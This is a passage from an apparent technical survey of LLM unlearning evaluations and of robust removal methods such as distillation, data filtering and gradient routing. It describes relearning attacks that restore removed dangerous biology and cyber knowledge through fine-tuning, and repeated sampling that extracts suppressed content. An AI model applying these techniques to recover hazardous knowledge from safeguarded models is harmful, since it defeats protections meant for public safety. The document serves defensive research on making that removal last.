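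Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found the opposite problem in TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it had never seen the facts. Training it on some multiple-choice questions about these authors still clearly improved its answers to the other questions. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess.

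If the company has no retrained chatbot to use as a control, it could add questions about people who were never in the training data. If accuracy rises as much for them as for the 100 forgotten people, the chatbot is probably guessing.

### Facts that can't teach one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced the split into training and test facts. They define removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly unlearned the date should end up with weights that don't differ in any predictable way. In symbols, the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the answer Y share no information:

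$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

Nobody can directly calculate how much of the information remains in a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger explains that retraining should make the model "try" to answer, but accuracy on facts held out of the retraining should stay low if the information is gone.

They used four sets of facts with as little overlap as possible:

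- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- exam questions from MMLU, with different subjects for training and testing
- questions from WMDP, the benchmark of dangerous knowledge, after removing those that relied on the same information
- random birthdays of invented people, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning

In each case they made Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts, retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The unlearning methods they tried were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent with a retain loss. For the main results, they allowed unlearning to reduce accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. The model unlearned the facts from plain text, but they retrained and tested it with multiple-choice questions.

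Deeb and Roger measured the result with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For the three sets that Llama had learned in its main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Correct guesses count towards this rate, but if the original model scored 80% on questions with four options, a model that guessed every answer would have a recovery rate of only 31%.

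Deeb and Roger ran a control only for the birthdays. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% after retraining, a little above chance. For the other three sets, they rely on the argument that the facts are independent. This is plausible for dates, since knowing the year of one event seldom reveals the year of another.

For the birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, the control's 31.2% would correspond to a recovery rate of about 31%, so these two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short fine-tuning run are easier to remove, which would also apply to TOFU.

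To check that the retraining test can find hidden knowledge, researchers built a model that certainly had some. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

A low score after retraining is weaker evidence, because a model might still store each fact in a different place, so that recovering some facts wouldn't help with the rest. The test also can't assess skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill teaches other parts.

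### What later work has changed

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and offer an explanation for the quick recovery. A model's internal representations vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others. Unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, and retraining easily changes them back. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that retraining reverses in direction k after T steps is

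$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where σ_k² is the variance in that direction and c is a constant. With cT = 3, retraining reverses 95% of the change in a direction with variance 1, but only 3% in a direction with variance 0.01.

On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, RMU reduced accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining raised it to 54.6%. With the best newer combination of methods, which also targets the minor directions, retraining raised accuracy only from 25.9% to 31.6%. This is a large improvement. The theory explains why retraining has trouble reversing the change, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

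A model damaged by unlearning may also relearn little, which can look like successful removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that models whose general abilities had collapsed recovered little when retrained, whereas RMU models regained 27 percentage points. The company should therefore check that its unlearned chatbot can still learn unrelated new facts at a normal speed.

Many researchers still retrain on the forget set itself. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did so for one pass through the data, and the two leading methods in their comparison, BLADE and PDU, lost some of their effect. Such training also teaches the answers, as it did in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) improves on this by including a retrained model for comparison. After unlearning on TOFU, models trained with gradient ascent, NPO or refusals quickly regained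 the answers. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but didn't match the retrained model.

The result also depends on how testers score answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues retrained unlearned models and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. When they counted the most probable letter (A, B, C or D) as the model's answer, accuracy returned to about its original level. When they compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, accuracy stayed below that level, especially after NPO. They conclude that existing tests can both overstate and understate what a model has forgotten. The company should therefore also ask its chatbot to write out the employer's name.

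### Similar wording or hidden knowledge?

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) introduced the term "benign relearning" for cases where training on harmless text restores unlearned content that the text doesn't contain. The paper attributes this to association. If a model memorised "Anthony Mark" and then unlearned it, training on text that mentions only "Anthony" can bring back "Mark" as well. Results from a later benchmark, BLUR, seemed to support this explanation, because text on a closely related topic restored more than unrelated text did.

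*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in that comparison. The related texts were longer, so the models had trained on them for more steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of their advantage disappeared. For a model that had unlearned *Harry Potter*, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

They then tested the effects of topic and sentence form separately on TOFU. After Llama 2 7B had unlearned ten authors, they retrained it and checked whether it would again give those authors' full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for different authors' full names, in the same form as the test questions. In one comparison, the first set restored no names in 47 steps, while the second restored 20% after 11 steps and 80% after 23.

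This happened because unlearning had suppressed the phrase that began most answers, "The full name of the author is", more than the names. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues supplied the opening of the answer, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without retraining. When they paraphrased the questions before unlearning, the model eventually stopped producing the names even when given the opening.

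This weakens the idea that retraining on related topics restores forgotten content, because similar wording explains what brought the names back. But the names must still have come from the model's weights, since the second retraining set didn't contain them and a model could hardly guess a full name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti from the names of other authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues provide a partial check with a smaller model retrained without the forgotten authors. When it was asked 128 times for the author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date, its closest answer was "Amos Golan", not the correct "Moshe Ben-David".

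The finding makes negative results less convincing. If the company retrained its chatbot only on other facts about the woman, her employer's name might stay hidden because the sentences had the wrong form. The test should include questions worded like those used for unlearning, as well as varied ones.

### Preference-tuned models

Deeb and Roger didn't test preference-tuning. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with dedicated unlearning methods on the same model and found both largely reversible.

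Yoon, Hong and colleagues also made this comparison on TOFU, using the retraining questions about other authors' names. DPO and training on refusals suppressed the names to be forgotten sooner than gradient ascent and NPO. But during retraining, the models trained with DPO or refusals recovered almost all the names within a few steps, while those trained with gradient ascent or NPO recovered fewer. Because the names are so hard to guess, this is good evidence that DPO had mostly hidden them. However, the experiment involved only ten authors, whom the model had learned about through fine-tuning.

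### Recognising faces

Models that answer questions about pictures can also recover what they seemed to have forgotten. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) made a model with 3 billion parameters forget the faces of three celebrities and keep those of seven others. They then retrained it on some of the forgotten people's pictures, using the original model's answers as labels. For SLUG, which changes only selected weights, retraining on 1% of the pictures undid more than 80% of the forgetting. For Mmunlearner, the most robust method, the forgetting lasted until retraining used half of the pictures.

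There were three people and at most 500 pictures of each, so 1% is no more than 15 pictures in total. Recovery from so few suggests that the model still held information about the faces. But the labels usually contained the right names, so a model never trained on pictures of these people might also learn the three faces quickly. Training such a model on the same pictures, as a control, would settle this.

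Retraining on unrelated pictures did not restore the names. It made the model worse at naming the people it was supposed to retain, so its continued failure to name the unlearned people may only reflect damage to the model. In the text experiments, by contrast, retraining on filler sometimes restored the unlearned content.

*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports much stronger resistance to relearning. Retraining the model on 20% of the forgotten pictures raised its accuracy on questions about them only from 29.3% to 30.6%. The two studies used different methods and data, so their results don't contradict each other.

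The form of the question matters for faces as well. In Lin and colleagues' study, a model that had undergone unlearning with a method called RAZOR named a forgotten person in only 6% of pictures, but answered yes in 93% when asked whether the picture showed that person. This could mean that the model could still identify them, but a general tendency to answer yes could produce the same result.

### Asking more than once

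All these tests can miss knowledge if they record only one greedy answer per question. A name might rise from almost zero to a probability of 30% during retraining without ever becoming the greedy answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues, whose repeated sampling exposed leaks in many unlearned models, measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k answers:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big]$$

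Each score S runs from 0 to 1. If answers either leak or don't, and c of n sampled answers leak, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose the company samples 200 answers about the woman's employer and two name it. Someone who asks 64 times then has an estimated 54% chance of seeing the name at least once.

The table shows results for a small Llama 3.2 model on TOFU. The model's answer counts as a leak if the correct answer follows from it. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO.

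| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues' method | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Much of NPO's apparent leakage is lucky guessing, since the retrained model reached 0.622 without having seen the forgotten authors. But the gap between NPO and the retrained model grew from 0.037 with one sample to 0.123 with 128, so a single sample would have understated what NPO left behind. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method leaked far less than the retrained model, so it suppresses the answers very well but doesn't meet the standard of matching a retrained model.

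The sampling settings affect the result too. When Reisizadeh and colleagues let the model choose only among its few most likely words, leakage on TOFU barely rose as they drew more samples. The company can use such settings to protect its own chatbot, but testing with them shows little about what someone with the weights could extract.

### Choosing a test

The table below lists the tests and the standards of forgetting they relate to. The three standards are that the model rarely produces the content, that it answers like a retrained model, and that it relearns the content no faster than a model that never had it.

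| Test | What it detects | What it can miss | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer per question | Content that is still the model's preferred answer | Less likely answers and other wordings | Rarity, weakly |
| Repeated sampling | Content that appears only occasionally | Knowledge that these questions don't bring out | Rarity |
| Paraphrases, hints and yes-or-no questions | Content that depends on the form of the question | Forms that nobody tried | Rarity, in the worst case |
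| Comparison with a retrained model's answers | Leaks beyond guessing, and unusual refusals | Knowledge that doesn't affect the answers | Retraining |
| Probes of hidden states | Content that a decoder can read inside the model | Content stored in a form the decoder can't read; the decoder may also learn answers itself | Relearning, indirectly |
| Retraining on the forgotten content | How easily someone with the data can restore it | Whether the model kept the content or learned it again, unless there is a control | Relearning, only with a control |
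| Retraining on other facts, with a control | Hidden knowledge that returns without being taught | Facts hidden separately, skills, and knowledge in models too damaged to recover | Relearning |

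## Making the removal last by distillation or data filtering

Most unlearned models quickly relearned the removed content in relearning tests. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found in small models that even an unlearned model whose outputs exactly matched a retrained model's relearned the content faster than the retrained model did.

### The same outputs from different starting points

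They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and chose Korean as the content to remove. They trained a second model of the same design on the English alone, which gave them a true retrained model. They then used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", to train the bilingual model further on text in both languages until it matched the English-only model's next-word probabilities. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell almost to zero, so the bilingual model now behaved as if it had never seen Korean.

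They then trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps at ten different learning rates, and recorded the fastest relearning at each point. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model. The result was the same for a 300-million-parameter model that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

A third model started from random weights and learned from the same English-only teacher. It also matched the teacher's outputs, but it relearned Korean about as slowly as the teacher. The two students differed only in their starting weights, so the bilingual student must have kept something from its earlier training that helped it relearn Korean.

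The gradient of the loss helps explain this. For token v with logit z_v, it is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=p_\theta(v)-p_{\text{teacher}}(v)$$

If the student gives a word probability 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the gradient on the word's logit is 0.59, so training lowers the logit. Once the student also reaches 0.01, the gradient is zero and no longer changes the weights, even if they still contain what the student needs to relearn the word.

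This counts against any method that trains an existing model only on its outputs. RLHF, DPO and NPO all do this, and they provide less information than the English-only teacher, which gave a probability for every possible next word. If Korean was still easy to recover after that training, preference-tuning is unlikely to do better. The experiment doesn't prove that output training always leaves the content in the model, though. Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data, and a single fact about one woman might be easier to remove.

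The same doubt applies to steering methods that developers later build into the weights. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) steers a model with two auxiliary models, much as DExperts does, and then trains the original model to imitate the steered outputs. Only one model then has to run instead of three, but its training starts from the original weights.

### Teaching a new model

The company has no retrained chatbot to use as a teacher, so Lee, Foote and colleagues next tried teachers that had only undergone unlearning. They used three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every possible next word equal probability on unwanted text. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised student of the same size.

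Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the original training data, and distillation needed no labels. The distillation text still included Korean, but the student didn't learn the language from it because it was trained only to match the teacher's predictions, which were useless for Korean. If the company also used ordinary next-word training, as developers often do when they distil, the student could learn the woman's biography from her pages.

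The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a retrained model. The weakest result came from RMU in the arithmetic experiment, where the teacher was poor. That teacher solved 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it should have kept and 6.8% of those it should have forgotten, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. *DUET* (2026) also found that a model damaged by gradient ascent makes a bad teacher. Its student forgot too little and lost general knowledge.

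An image generator distilled from an unedited model can still draw the unwanted concept, because distillation alone does not remove anything the teacher model still produces. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) combines unlearning with distillation for small image generators, and reduced each forgotten class to at most 1.25% of the generated images.

### Damaging the old model instead of discarding it

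A new student needs about as many training steps as the original model did. To reduce this cost, Lee, Foote and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student is the unlearned model itself, and with α = β = 1 it is a new random network. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and its noise value is −0.20. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.188. Most of this change comes from shrinking the old weight, and α mattered much more than β in the experiments. The student then learns from the undamaged unlearned model until it recovers 95% of that model's performance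 on retained material or has gone through the training data once.

They measured robustness as the share of the gap between plain unlearning and perfect data filtering that UNDO closed. For example, if relearning brought the unlearned model to 80% accuracy, the filtered model to 20% and the UNDO model to 35%, UNDO would have closed 45 of the 60 points, or 75%. Larger values of α made the model more robust but also made it take longer to repair. For Korean, α = 0.2 already helped, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched perfect filtering while using 60–80% of the compute and needing labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

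That compute figure is based only on the number of training steps. Each distillation step also runs the teacher, which typically adds about a third more compute, so distillation may save only about 20% compared with retraining, or nothing.

The results were weaker on WMDP, the benchmark of dangerous knowledge. Here Lee, Foote and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, with α = 0.25 and β = 0. UNDO slowed relearning after both MaxEnt and RMU, but it lowered scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general performance. Stronger damage was worse:

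| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last figure is no better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the short repair, which distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Gemma was trained on. In the smaller experiments, a student with α = 0.6 needed between 20% and 35% of the original amount, which for Gemma would be at least 400 billion tokens. A large developer could afford that, but nobody knows yet whether the strong results would then carry over to Gemma.

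More careful unlearning might make distillation unnecessary. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared 50 unlearning runs. Later fine-tuning usually reversed the forgetting that happened after the loss on retained text had risen by more than 0.1%, while earlier forgetting lasted. The paper used the same fine-tuning attack on every run, so a stronger attack might still reverse the earlier forgetting.

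### Leaving the content out from the start

A developer can remove unwanted text from the data before training a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering.

The full filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. It used an estimated 0.83% as much compute as training the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the word list flags, between 8% and 10% of the total.

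Data filtering lowered the models' scores on dangerous biology without visible loss elsewhere. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had to revise the WMDP biology test, because a model can score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model is never shown the options together, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

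The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so the need for computing power won't stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training text would be harder.

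A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers found that models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering therefore suits the woman's biography better than the insults. But the company would have to know about her before training, and she complained afterwards.

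### Confining the content to weights that can be deleted

Filters miss some documents, and what the model learns from those documents is spread across its weights. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed controlling where a model stores what it learns. During training, a mask on the gradients determines which weights each example can change. Developers can direct the unwanted material into one part of the network and delete that part later.

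Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking). They set aside a few attention heads and neurons for the unwanted material and used three rules:

- Examples labelled as unwanted change only the reserved weights.
- Examples labelled as wanted run with the reserved weights set to zero.
- Unlabelled examples train the whole model normally.

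After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently. Once those weights specialise in a subject during training, unlabelled text about it mostly changes them, so the third rule lets little unwanted text affect the rest of the model. In a test with English and Spanish stories, a model saw 144 million tokens of Spanish without labels. After deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that amount.

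SGTM also removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model took 350 steps to relearn the subject, as many as a model trained with strict filtering, compared with 50 for a model that had undergone RMU. SGTM needed about 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each sensitive subject its own small module. Their method, GRAM, lets a developer switch subjects such as virology or cybersecurity on and off in one model, instead of training a separate model for each combination. GRAM closely matched data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with one training run instead of five. When half the labels were missing, the GRAM model predicted text on removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training,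 compared with 85% for filtering. The relearning test was a mild attack, using only about half a million tokens per subject.

These methods have to begin before the model learns the material. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method intended to move knowledge within a finished model. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. It adds eight experts to each layer and trains them on the unwanted material, while the original experts train on general text without the new ones. The developers then delete the new experts and use a light round of RMU to suppress what remains.

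The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, in percent. Fine-tuning means training on 250 million tokens from a collection of ordinary instructions, without its life-science parts.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
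| Fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the fifth row, in which the developer fine-tunes the complete model and deletes the new experts just before release. But someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the fourth row is closer to what they could achieve. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned accuracy almost exactly to its level after deletion alone. This suggests that fine-tuning undid the RMU suppression but not the deletion. Part of the recovery may be better guessing, since choosing the longest answer scores well on this test.

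### Costs and a practical order

| Approach | Starting point | Main extra cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, then a new student | Existing model | About as many steps as the original training | 300 million parameters |
| UNDO at full strength | Existing model | 60–80% of the steps of retraining | 300 million |
| REX | Existing mixture-of-experts model | Further training of experts and router | 35 billion |
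| Data filtering | New training run | Under 1% of training compute | 6.9 billion |
| SGTM | New training run | About 5–6% more compute | 254 million |
| GRAM | New training run | Small extra modules | 5 billion |

Filtering is by far the cheapest if the company is going to train a new model anyway. For the chatbot it already has, distillation makes most sense when it also wants a smaller, faster version, because it then pays for the distillation in any case. A reasonable order would be:

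1. Suppress the biography at once, with a filter or preference-tuning.
2. Use unlearning to make a teacher that no longer predicts the woman's details in any wording and still does well on everything else.
3. Distil this teacher into a new or heavily damaged student, using as much of the original training text as the company can afford.
4. Run a relearning test with a control, then delete the original model and the teacher.

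Lee, Foote and colleagues tested the second and third steps together, followed by relearning, but none of their teachers had undergone RLHF, DPO or NPO. Other experiments tested preference-tuning alone and found that it suppresses outputs, which retraining often restores. None of the studies here distilled a preference-tuned teacher into a new student, then measured how fast the student relearned. The effect of preference-tuning on the newer methods is also unclear. Roland and colleagues don't know whether RLHF would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules, and Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on instructions.

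A model trained to refuse might make a poor teacher for distillation. When the refusal-trained chatbot in the earlier example didn't refuse, it still named the woman's employer 60% of the time. Distillation copies the teacher's predictions at every word of the training text, not only its answers to questions. If a page contains the woman's name followed by "works at", the teacher may still predict the right hospital, and the student would learn the fact from that prediction. NPO is more promising because it lowers the probability of the unwanted text itself, as the gradient-ascent teacher's training did. Researchers could test this by making DPO, NPO and MaxEnt versions of one model, distilling each into an identical, randomly initialized student, and comparing how quickly the students relearn what was removed.
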